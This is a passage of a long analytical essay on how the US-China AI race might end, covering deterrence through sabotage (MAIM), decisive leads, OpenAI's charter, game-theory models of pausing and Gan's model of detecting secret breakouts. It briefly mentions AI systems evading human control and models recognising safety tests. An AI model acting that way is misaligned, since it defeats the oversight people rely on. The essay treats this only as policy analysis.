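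By this reasoning, a pause in AI development could prolong the race. A company that was about to fall out of contention could use the time to catch up, and the race would resume with the rivals closer together. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, rivals cut corners on safety when they know they are close, which suggests that the resumed race would also be more dangerous.

The record of wars between states gives Luttwak little support. Abroad Review counts 72 endings between 1946 and 2023, of which 33 came through diplomacy and 39 through victory or petering out. Fighting resumed within ten years after 15% of the diplomatic endings and 33% of the others. Luttwak could answer that he objected to ceasefires imposed from outside, and that rivals who reach their own settlement may have had less to fight about. The 33% figure also covers wars that petered out, which he would not count as finished.

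Civil wars fit his argument better. In Kreutz's data, the odds that a civil war would resume in a given year were about 75% lower after a government victory than after fighting that had faded out. Rebel victories had no clear effect. Negotiated endings had no clear effect without peacekeepers but seemed to reduce the odds by about two-thirds with them, though the evidence for this reduction was weak. Walter's work on guarantees would predict this difference.

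Luttwak also thought the Dayton accords of 1995 had left Bosnia divided into armed camps whose priority would be to prepare for the next war. Bosnia's politics remained bitterly divided, but its rival forces merged into one army in 2006, and war did not return in the 25 years after he wrote.

His argument is harder to apply to AI, because racing does not wear the loser down as battle does. Even in war, exhaustion can work slowly. The wars in Angola, Sudan and Sri Lanka lasted for decades.

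### A lead that rivals cannot close

Advocates of keeping America's lead want to end the race with China by winning it. They hope for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. They expect whoever first achieves recursive self-improvement to pull far ahead of everyone else. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Advocates usually add that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would only let China win.

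In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described how the race might then end. A coalition of democracies would secure military superiority and offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for their support. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar case that year for a "decisive economic and military advantage".

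Fearon's model shows when a rival would give up. Suppose racing costs B 0.1 of the prize. If B's chance of winning falls below 0.1, B does better to stop, even if it gets no share of the prize. But if the prize were ten times as valuable and racing cost the same, B would continue until its chance fell below 0.01. So if the American government says the winner will take everything, it gives China a reason to keep racing even when China is very unlikely to win. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments could keep racing even if they knew the technology was unsafe, because each would fear defeat more than disaster.

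The United States tries to keep China's chances low by restricting its access to advanced chips. It introduced broad controls on the chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, and has tightened and loosened these controls several times since. Chips are easier to withhold than ideas because very few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and Khoja judge that powerful states could block the supply for months or years. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, and Meituan has already trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese ones.

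A follower can also learn from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can reproduce some of the leader's progress at much lower cost. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

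People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation helps China. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cited one unnamed US official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies help their rivals catch up whenever they sell access to their best models, and could avoid this only by turning away customers. Preventing distillation would do less to restore the lead if the other two are right.

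Theft could also shorten a lead. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. Two of Hendrycks and Khoja's critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Despite this, Hendrycks and Khoja think a decisive lead is possible, because a few months could be enough if AI systems were doing the research at machine speed.

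In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues that the transition will be slower, with many small steps and faster progress in some fields than in others. Testing and manufacturing even a brilliant discovery may take years, giving rivals time to respond before it changes the balance of power. Whether a lead ends the race therefore depends heavily on how quickly a follower can catch up.

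A large lead may also be less useful than its advocates hope. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get what it wanted. Iraq is a weaker example because American forces did overthrow Saddam Hussein, though they could not control what followed. China is much stronger than any of these opponents and has nuclear weapons. An American lead short of dominance might produce a long standoff like the Cold War, with both sides better armed than before.

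The hope of a decisive lead could also provoke rivals to attack preventively. Mateusz cites *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this makes the usual reason for racing self-defeating.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using this danger to restrain the race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival control of superintelligence. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from seeking that control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

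Sabotage might begin with secret interference in a training run. If that failed, a state could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would strike before its rival's project succeeded, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat would hold back the most dangerous projects for some years while governments developed inspections and other forms of verification, so even its defenders see deterrence partly as a route to an agreement.

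David Abecassis examined the proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI. He set out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

- The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
- The side making the threat can detect when the rival crosses it.
- It can communicate the red line clearly.
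- It is able to carry out the threat.
- It is willing to do so.
- The threatened harm is greater than the rival's potential gain.
- The rival takes gains and harms into account.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. But AI takes over research gradually, and perhaps no single step will seem worth a war. METR had trouble judging how far Anthropic's models had automated research, even with access to the company's confidential evidence. A foreign intelligence service would normally see much less.

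Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a destructive enough cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. This comparison only partly helps, because everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the power grid, but a company could automate its research without outsiders noticing.

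Inspections would help, and the MAIM paper says states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI's essay points out that this is circular, because the threat is not believable until the state making it can see what its rival is doing. A state could avoid this circularity by threatening other targets until its rival admitted inspectors, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail.

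Sabotage also might not stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it.

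The threat of a delay may not deter a state from pursuing AI. Suppose that a state values dominance at 100, that its project costs 5, and that it has a 60% chance of success. Sabotage would do another 5 in damage and reduce the chance of success to 50%. The project is still worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. To deter the state, its rival would have to reduce the chance of success below 10%, or threaten further harm worth more than 40. Threatening further harm means threatening things the state values outside AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

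Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He thinks destroying hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory would require nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to bury. That makes them easy to find, but there may still be too many to destroy.

Mazarr worries more that the threat might frighten the government making it into striking too soon. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, knowing that if it waited too long it might lose the ability to strike. During the Cold War, by contrast, each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so neither had to act on an ambiguous warning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these fears, and that warnings and a clear ladder of escalation would make them easier to manage.

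They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison has become less reassuring since the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By early 2026 the two countries were fighting a wider war, and Abroad Review cites reports that Washington had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. The strikes may not have caused the later war, but they did not settle the dispute, and China could do far more damage than Iran.

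Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both make their societies more resilient to attacks and accidents. He would also disperse and protect data centres, which MAIM's defenders discourage because it could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. His plan might make war less likely, but it would not end the race, because he also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind.

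MIRI's alternative is to draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which are both easier to observe than research. This would prevent advanced AI development altogether, along with its benefits, and governments would have to decide that it was worthwhile before the danger was obvious.

### Leaving the race

Companies can end a contest more peacefully by giving up. In 2006, a year after talks on a single format failed, Toshiba's HD DVD and Sony's Blu-ray began competing to replace the DVD. Most of the big film studios supported only one of the two, so a buyer who chose the wrong player would miss many films. In January 2008 Warner Bros. said it would abandon HD DVD. Netflix, Best Buy and Walmart soon moved to Blu-ray, and on 19 February Toshiba said it would stop making HD DVD players.

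The market thus settled the matter in about six weeks, after negotiations had failed. But studios and shops had a strong reason to want a single winner, because two formats confused their customers. Businesses that use AI have no such reason, since they can use models from several companies and switch between them, so a second or third developer can survive. Toshiba also had many other businesses to fall back on, as Google does, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have little left if they stopped developing AI.

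In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to leave the race under certain conditions, citing concern about a late race to AGI that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details to be worked out in separate agreements.

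The promise left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI. In a tight race, OpenAI could always say that it was just as close. The promise would apply most clearly if a rival were far ahead, when OpenAI would have the least to offer and the least chance of winning. The promise also did nothing to slow the race before that point.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of OpenAI's principles published on 26 April, does not mention it. Altman wrote only that the company expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on the company's website on 24 June, so OpenAI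 had not clearly withdrawn the promise by then. Altman also said OpenAI would be open about how and why its principles change, but his statement does not explain why the promise is missing.

Even a company that kept such a promise could not stop others from joining the race. Staff who leave one developer can start another, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) traces much of the present race to that split. Blu-ray also faced new competition. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, a year before Toshiba gave up, and streaming later took much of the business that Blu-ray had won.

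The rising cost of frontier models may keep some newcomers out. If companies drop out faster than others replace them, the race could shrink to a few developers, who would still have reason to compete but would find it easier to negotiate. This is less likely because there are dozens of Chinese developers, and if an American company dropped out, they would have more customers to compete for.

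## Whether the racers would gain by stopping

Even a race between a few developers can be settled only if each would be better off under the settlement. This is usually safe to assume in a war, because fighting destroys things both sides value. Racing to build AI can also produce something valuable, so it is less obvious that rivals would gain by stopping. Some game theorists think they would, while others think rivals would keep racing even toward a disaster they could foresee.

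### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each racer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither can rely much on the other's promise to stop unless breaking it would bring some punishment. In a stag hunt, each racer does better by making the same choice as its rival. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each would rather have half a stag, but a hunter who keeps after the stag goes hungry if his partner leaves to chase a rabbit.

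The same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous it is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 10 to each of two rivals, both stopping 6, racing together 5, being left behind 1 and a catastrophe 0. If either side races, there is some risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. A can then expect the following:

| What they do | No risk | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B stops | 10 | 7 | 5 |
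| Both stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A stops, B races | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

At a 30% risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 7 by racing and only 6 by stopping. At 50%, racing against a stopped rival yields only 5, so A would rather stop too. A's preference switches at 40%, where racing alone and stopping together both yield 6. But even at 50%, A should race if B does, because racing yields 2.5 and stopping yields 0.5.

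When the risk is above 40%, assuring each side that the other will stop therefore matters more than threatening punishment. At a 50% risk, A does better to stop if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will stop. At an 80% risk, A needs to be only about 17% sure.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives a general rule for when the race becomes a stag hunt. This happens once the risk of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is how much better winning alone would be than both sides stopping, and D is how much worse a catastrophe would be than both sides stopping. In the example, W is 4 and D is 6, so the threshold is 40%. The threshold falls to 10% if D is nine times W, and to 1% if D is 99 times W.

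The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence could not work for AI unless the risk was "well north of 50%". Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country could not retaliate if its rival cheated. Under the essay's rule, a 50% threshold is right only if a catastrophe would be at most as bad as winning would be good.

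Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have said only that it is not zero. At 10%, the race is a stag hunt only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Not everyone does, and one reader of the essay pointed out that winning could be as good as a catastrophe is bad, because the winner might get to shape the whole future by its own values.

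### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AGI, and one of them always succeeds. Each country chooses only whether to accelerate at the expense of safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that doesn't accelerate has a chance x, less than one half, of beating one that does. If either accelerates, both lose c.

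Suppose that coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and a careful country beats an accelerating one with probability x. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the shared cost c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the race is a stag hunt, in which both being careful and both accelerating are stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, so two careful countries have no reason to change course if they believe the shared cost is above 2.

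Abraham and colleagues also let the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is only 1, so accelerating brings a net gain of 1 in the round when AGI arrives, but being careful earns 0.1 more in every other round. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, being careful gives up 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on average and earns 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. If the chance is 20%, it gives up 0.2 and earns only 0.08. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain once AGI seems close. Careful developers also probably don't earn more in the meantime, since better models attract customers.

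*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extended a related set of games to include accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, and found that these risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and his colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium serves a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and make their system safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

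Suppose that the states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (W = 1), and that small advantages matter a good deal. Racing then raises a state's chance of beating a paused rival from 50% to about 82%:

- Both pause: 0.5
- Race against a paused rival: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

Pausing is better if C is at least about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. In general, a state should join a paused rival if

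C ≥ W × (1 − P) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) / (1 − s) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and B measures how much racing speeds a state up (1.5 in the example).

If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the race is a stag hunt, in which each state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races, because it still has an 18% chance of reaching transformative AI first with a safe system. A moratorium is easier if W, the prize for winning, is smaller. If W falls to 0.7, a state should join a paused rival once C reaches 0.8, rather than 1.6.

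A leader and a follower may need different things from a deal. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 3, the leader should pause regardless of what the follower does. The follower should race even if the leader pauses, because racing gives it a much better chance of overtaking. Even if the United States was willing to stop for its own sake, it might then have to offer China something in return for stopping.

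These numbers depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose after reviewing expert surveys. Typical forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5%, but forecasts of other disasters, such as permanent loss of control, are higher. If racing carried a 5% risk, the model's threshold for joining a paused rival would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue that the race is a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival would then have reason to attack before the project succeeded. Such an advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of the system could also overpower their own country's institutions. Given these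 dangers, they conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

The argument that racing states would gain by stopping depends on the assumption that they care most about survival. A government that wants dominance might accept more danger, and officials who expect to control the AI system might welcome the concentration of power.

They also explain why a state that fears the technology might build it anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese system just as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would make refraining the better choice, even if cheating were still possible.

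### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, came to a much bleaker conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is safe and causes a disaster costing each of them D if it is not. The chance that it is safe is π, the leader pays I to deploy it, and the follower gets a share S of the benefits. Their expected payoffs are:

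- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so that loss doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. Leading is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and the follower gets nothing. Leading is then better than following if V exceeds 20. If V is 100 and D is 200, the leader expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 and the follower expects −100, so each player would rather lead. Deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region", because competition makes players deploy at an expected loss. If D doubles to 400, the region extends to 420.

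Players who trust themselves more than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If each believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, then with D at 200, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so each would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

Tan compares going first only with going second. If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60. He argues that Abraham and colleagues' model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and each player expects the other to accelerate. In the stag hunt, too, A should race if it is certain that B will. Tan's result shows how rivals who expect no restraint from each other could race to disaster, but not that they would refuse to stop if each could see the other stopping.

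Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail, so he looks for ways to change the payoffs. A developer could put down a deposit that it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as a planner acting for both players, the deposit would have to equal 2D, which nobody could afford if D were the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help. Sharing the benefits would also reduce the hurry, but a small share would do little. In the example, giving the follower a quarter of the benefits would raise the value at which players deploy from 20 to 40. Matching the planner's caution would take a share of about 48%, and the winner would have to honour the agreement to share.

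### Which assumptions decide the answer

The loser's fate matters more in some models than in others. In the LessWrong essay, it does not affect the level of risk at which the race becomes a stag hunt, because nobody loses if both sides stop. In Abraham and Roussel's models, someone wins even if both sides are careful, so a state can race to reduce its chance of losing. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits could therefore do more to support pacing, where the contest continues, than a complete halt.

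A better outcome for the loser could still make a halt slightly easier, because each side would need less assurance that the other would stop. If being left behind were worth 3 in the first example instead of 1, racing together would be worth about 6, since each racer has an even chance of losing. At a 50% risk, A would then need to be 60% sure that B would stop, rather than 67%.

In all these models, a catastrophe would hurt both sides, but they differ on whether one side can make it less likely by holding back. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses might still win the race and prevent the catastrophe, whereas in Tan's, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, so pausing doesn't reduce the risk.

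Rivals may also disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 50% and B at 30%, A would stop if B did, but B would race regardless. A can foresee this, so it races too. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse to stop. If each of five has an independent 20% chance of judging the risk too low to justify stopping, there is a 67% chance that at least one will.

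A false belief that a rival is racing can start a race in the same way. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" were almost entirely responsible for constructing and promoting the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. There is some evidence against this conclusion. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

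Leopold Aschenbrenner disputes the assumption that racing makes a catastrophe more likely. He argued in 2024 that a country with "a healthy lead" could spend part of it on safety when the work mattered most, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China did not attack first and the American government cared about safety. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

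### Whether the danger is overstated

Some sceptics reject the risk figures altogether. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, which is assumed to be something people cannot yet conceive of. Like Mazarr, he expects practical obstacles to slow the effects of even brilliant ideas. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

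In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent of respondents saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Surveys like this show that the worry is common among specialists, but experts in building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

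If AI changes the world slowly, it is less dangerous, but countries or companies also have less reason to race, because coming second would be only a small disadvantage. The case for racing is strongest if AI brings sudden, overwhelming power with little risk of losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman think this combination is unlikely, because they expect the rapid improvement that would create such power to also make AI harder to control.

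### What delay would cost

Stopping also postpones any benefits. Roussel and colleagues quote a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreement that bound China would address the concern about China's advantage but not the delay to innovation.

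In the first example, a mutual halt was worth 6 to each side, and racing together was worth 5 even without any risk. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases might value racing together at 7 instead. Both sides would then gain from a mutual halt only if the risk was above about 14%. Between 14% and 40%, each would still be tempted to cheat. Above 40%, assurance that the other side would stop would be enough, as before.

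The strongest version of this objection is that people would die during a pause whom advanced AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people alive today count. A year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Delay would be easier to justify if future generations also counted, or if we expected cures to take years to reach patients. But if a pause did nothing to make AI safer, no reduction in extinction risk would offset the deaths.

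Tan argues that the losses from waiting are finite and recoverable, whereas global ruin is neither. That may be true for humanity as a whole, but not for people who would die during the delay.

Leaders may also weigh how long they themselves could live. In the comments on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader suggested that rapid progress could decide whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The essay's author replied that most government decision-makers were not considering this, although heads of AI companies might be. An elderly leader who did consider it might accept a far larger risk than the public would.

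### What evidence would change these views

People who doubt the danger would have reason to reconsider if AI systems repeatedly evaded human control outside tests, or if automated research began to speed up progress sharply. Those who fear a catastrophe should lower their estimates of the risk if much more capable systems remained under control despite having real opportunities to escape it. Passing safety tests would be weaker evidence, because models can recognise some tests.

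How long leads last would be evidence of how badly the loser would fare. If followers keep catching up within months as AI takes over more research, winning is worth less and a moratorium becomes easier to justify. If the gap widens with each generation of models, leaders have more to gain by racing and followers have more to fear from losing.

Tan predicts that even a serious accident, short of an existential one, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything. If rivals slowed down together after such an accident while still believing that the winner would take nearly everything, his model would be missing something important. The stag hunt model would be less convincing if a government that agreed the risk of catastrophe was high kept racing after seeing good evidence that its rival had stopped.

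Evidence of how much safer each extra year makes AI would be the most useful to people worried about the downsides of delay. A short pause could help measure this if researchers listed beforehand the safety problems they expected to solve. If they solved few of them, the case for a longer pause would be weaker, though that result might also mean that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought.

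## Whether cheating could be detected in time

Even a racer willing to stop if its rival does needs a way to know that the rival has stopped. The rival could attempt a breakout by promising to pause, continuing to work in secret and emerging with a lead. Verification protects against this only if it detects the breakout within the response window, the time a party has to discover the breakout and respond before the lead becomes decisive.

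*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that window would change while two countries paused frontier AI together. The model gives a test for any such pause, including the five-year one in *Plan A*.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, research adds a steady amount each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to copy.

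Suppose that the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 3.4 + 13.3 = 16.7 points a month, a speed that would close the gap in six months. But if the leader halts, the follower is still 31 points behind after six months and takes 12 months to draw level. The general formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

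Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. In the example, u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, which gives 12 months.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as chips multiply and AI systems help with the work. The model starts from the same 12 months because Gan chose the settings to match a judgement by Kokotajlo's team. With those settings, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share, which is partly what is in dispute when people disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese companies. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

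If both countries pause, the catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover a secret project and restart its own work.

### When cheating stops paying

To work out when a country would cheat, Gan assumes that it values survival at 1 and full control of powerful AI at another 4. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each expects half of the control if they make the same choice. The payoffs are then:

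- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Break out while the rival waits: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Wait while the rival breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Monitoring changes the choice because a country that catches its rival cheating in time will resume racing, which is worth 1.0 to it, while waiting is worth only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to resume racing is believable without an outside guarantor, so monitoring could ease the commitment problem.

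Cheating is therefore a gamble. If the cheat has a probability q of escaping detection, it can expect 3.2q + 1.0(1 − q). This is no better than the 2.5 from pausing if q is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month it would produce if a country were cheating. The chance of no finding during a response window of w months is e<sup>−mw</sup>, so deterrence requires

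m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which means about one finding every 31 months.

This is a low standard. At that level, a breakout would have a 68% chance of succeeding before monitoring caught it. Cheating wouldn't benefit the cheater on average, but a government that feared for its survival might not be satisfied with an average. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

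The countries also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. Gan sets the burden on each at 27 × m, where m is the monitoring rate in findings a month. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Even at that limit, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of success.

There must be enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that countries refuse to consent to it. The minimum and maximum levels are equal when the response window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With any shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by pausing.

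### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the countries keep installing chips during the pause. Their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles their research capacity every year. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it takes less time to reach the leader's frozen position.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed for deterrence | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
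|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18, pausing is still slightly better than racing, which yields 1.0. At month 24, pausing is worse, and both countries would refuse to continue. The deal holds until month 18.9, when the window passes 6.89 months.

The leader's visible advantage is the same at month 24 of the pause as on the first day. In the shifts in power that Powell described, by contrast, a declining state can see the change coming in the balance of power itself. Negotiators who looked only at the gap between the two countries' models would miss the change and might set an inspection schedule that became useless. Discovering a secret project ten months after it began would be soon enough if the project started when the pause did, but too late if it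 started at month 12.

The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the deal would last only until month 10.9. If the countries stopped adding chips as well as pausing research, the window would stop shrinking, which strengthens the case for MIRI's proposal to limit chip production.

### What would make the deal last longer

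Gan varied the example one feature at a time:

| Change to the example | How long the deal holds |
|---|---|
| No change | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | Until month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power but is six months behind | Never |
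| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Until month 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. The model stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause because, by then, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. This cutoff does not mean that deterrence fails at that point.

Equal safety research makes the pause itself safer. Gan assumes that, while both countries pause, it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and leaves the countries more to spend on preventing it. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the deal would still last longer than it would without the research unless this raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

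Closely matched rivals have less time to detect cheating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a deal possible at the start. If the two countries were exactly level, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead. Whether a deal would hold then depends on how large a lead must be to matter, and none would hold if six months were decisive.

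Chip controls and better security against copying could allow more time to detect cheating. Halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. But China would have little reason to welcome a deal that worked only while China stayed behind.

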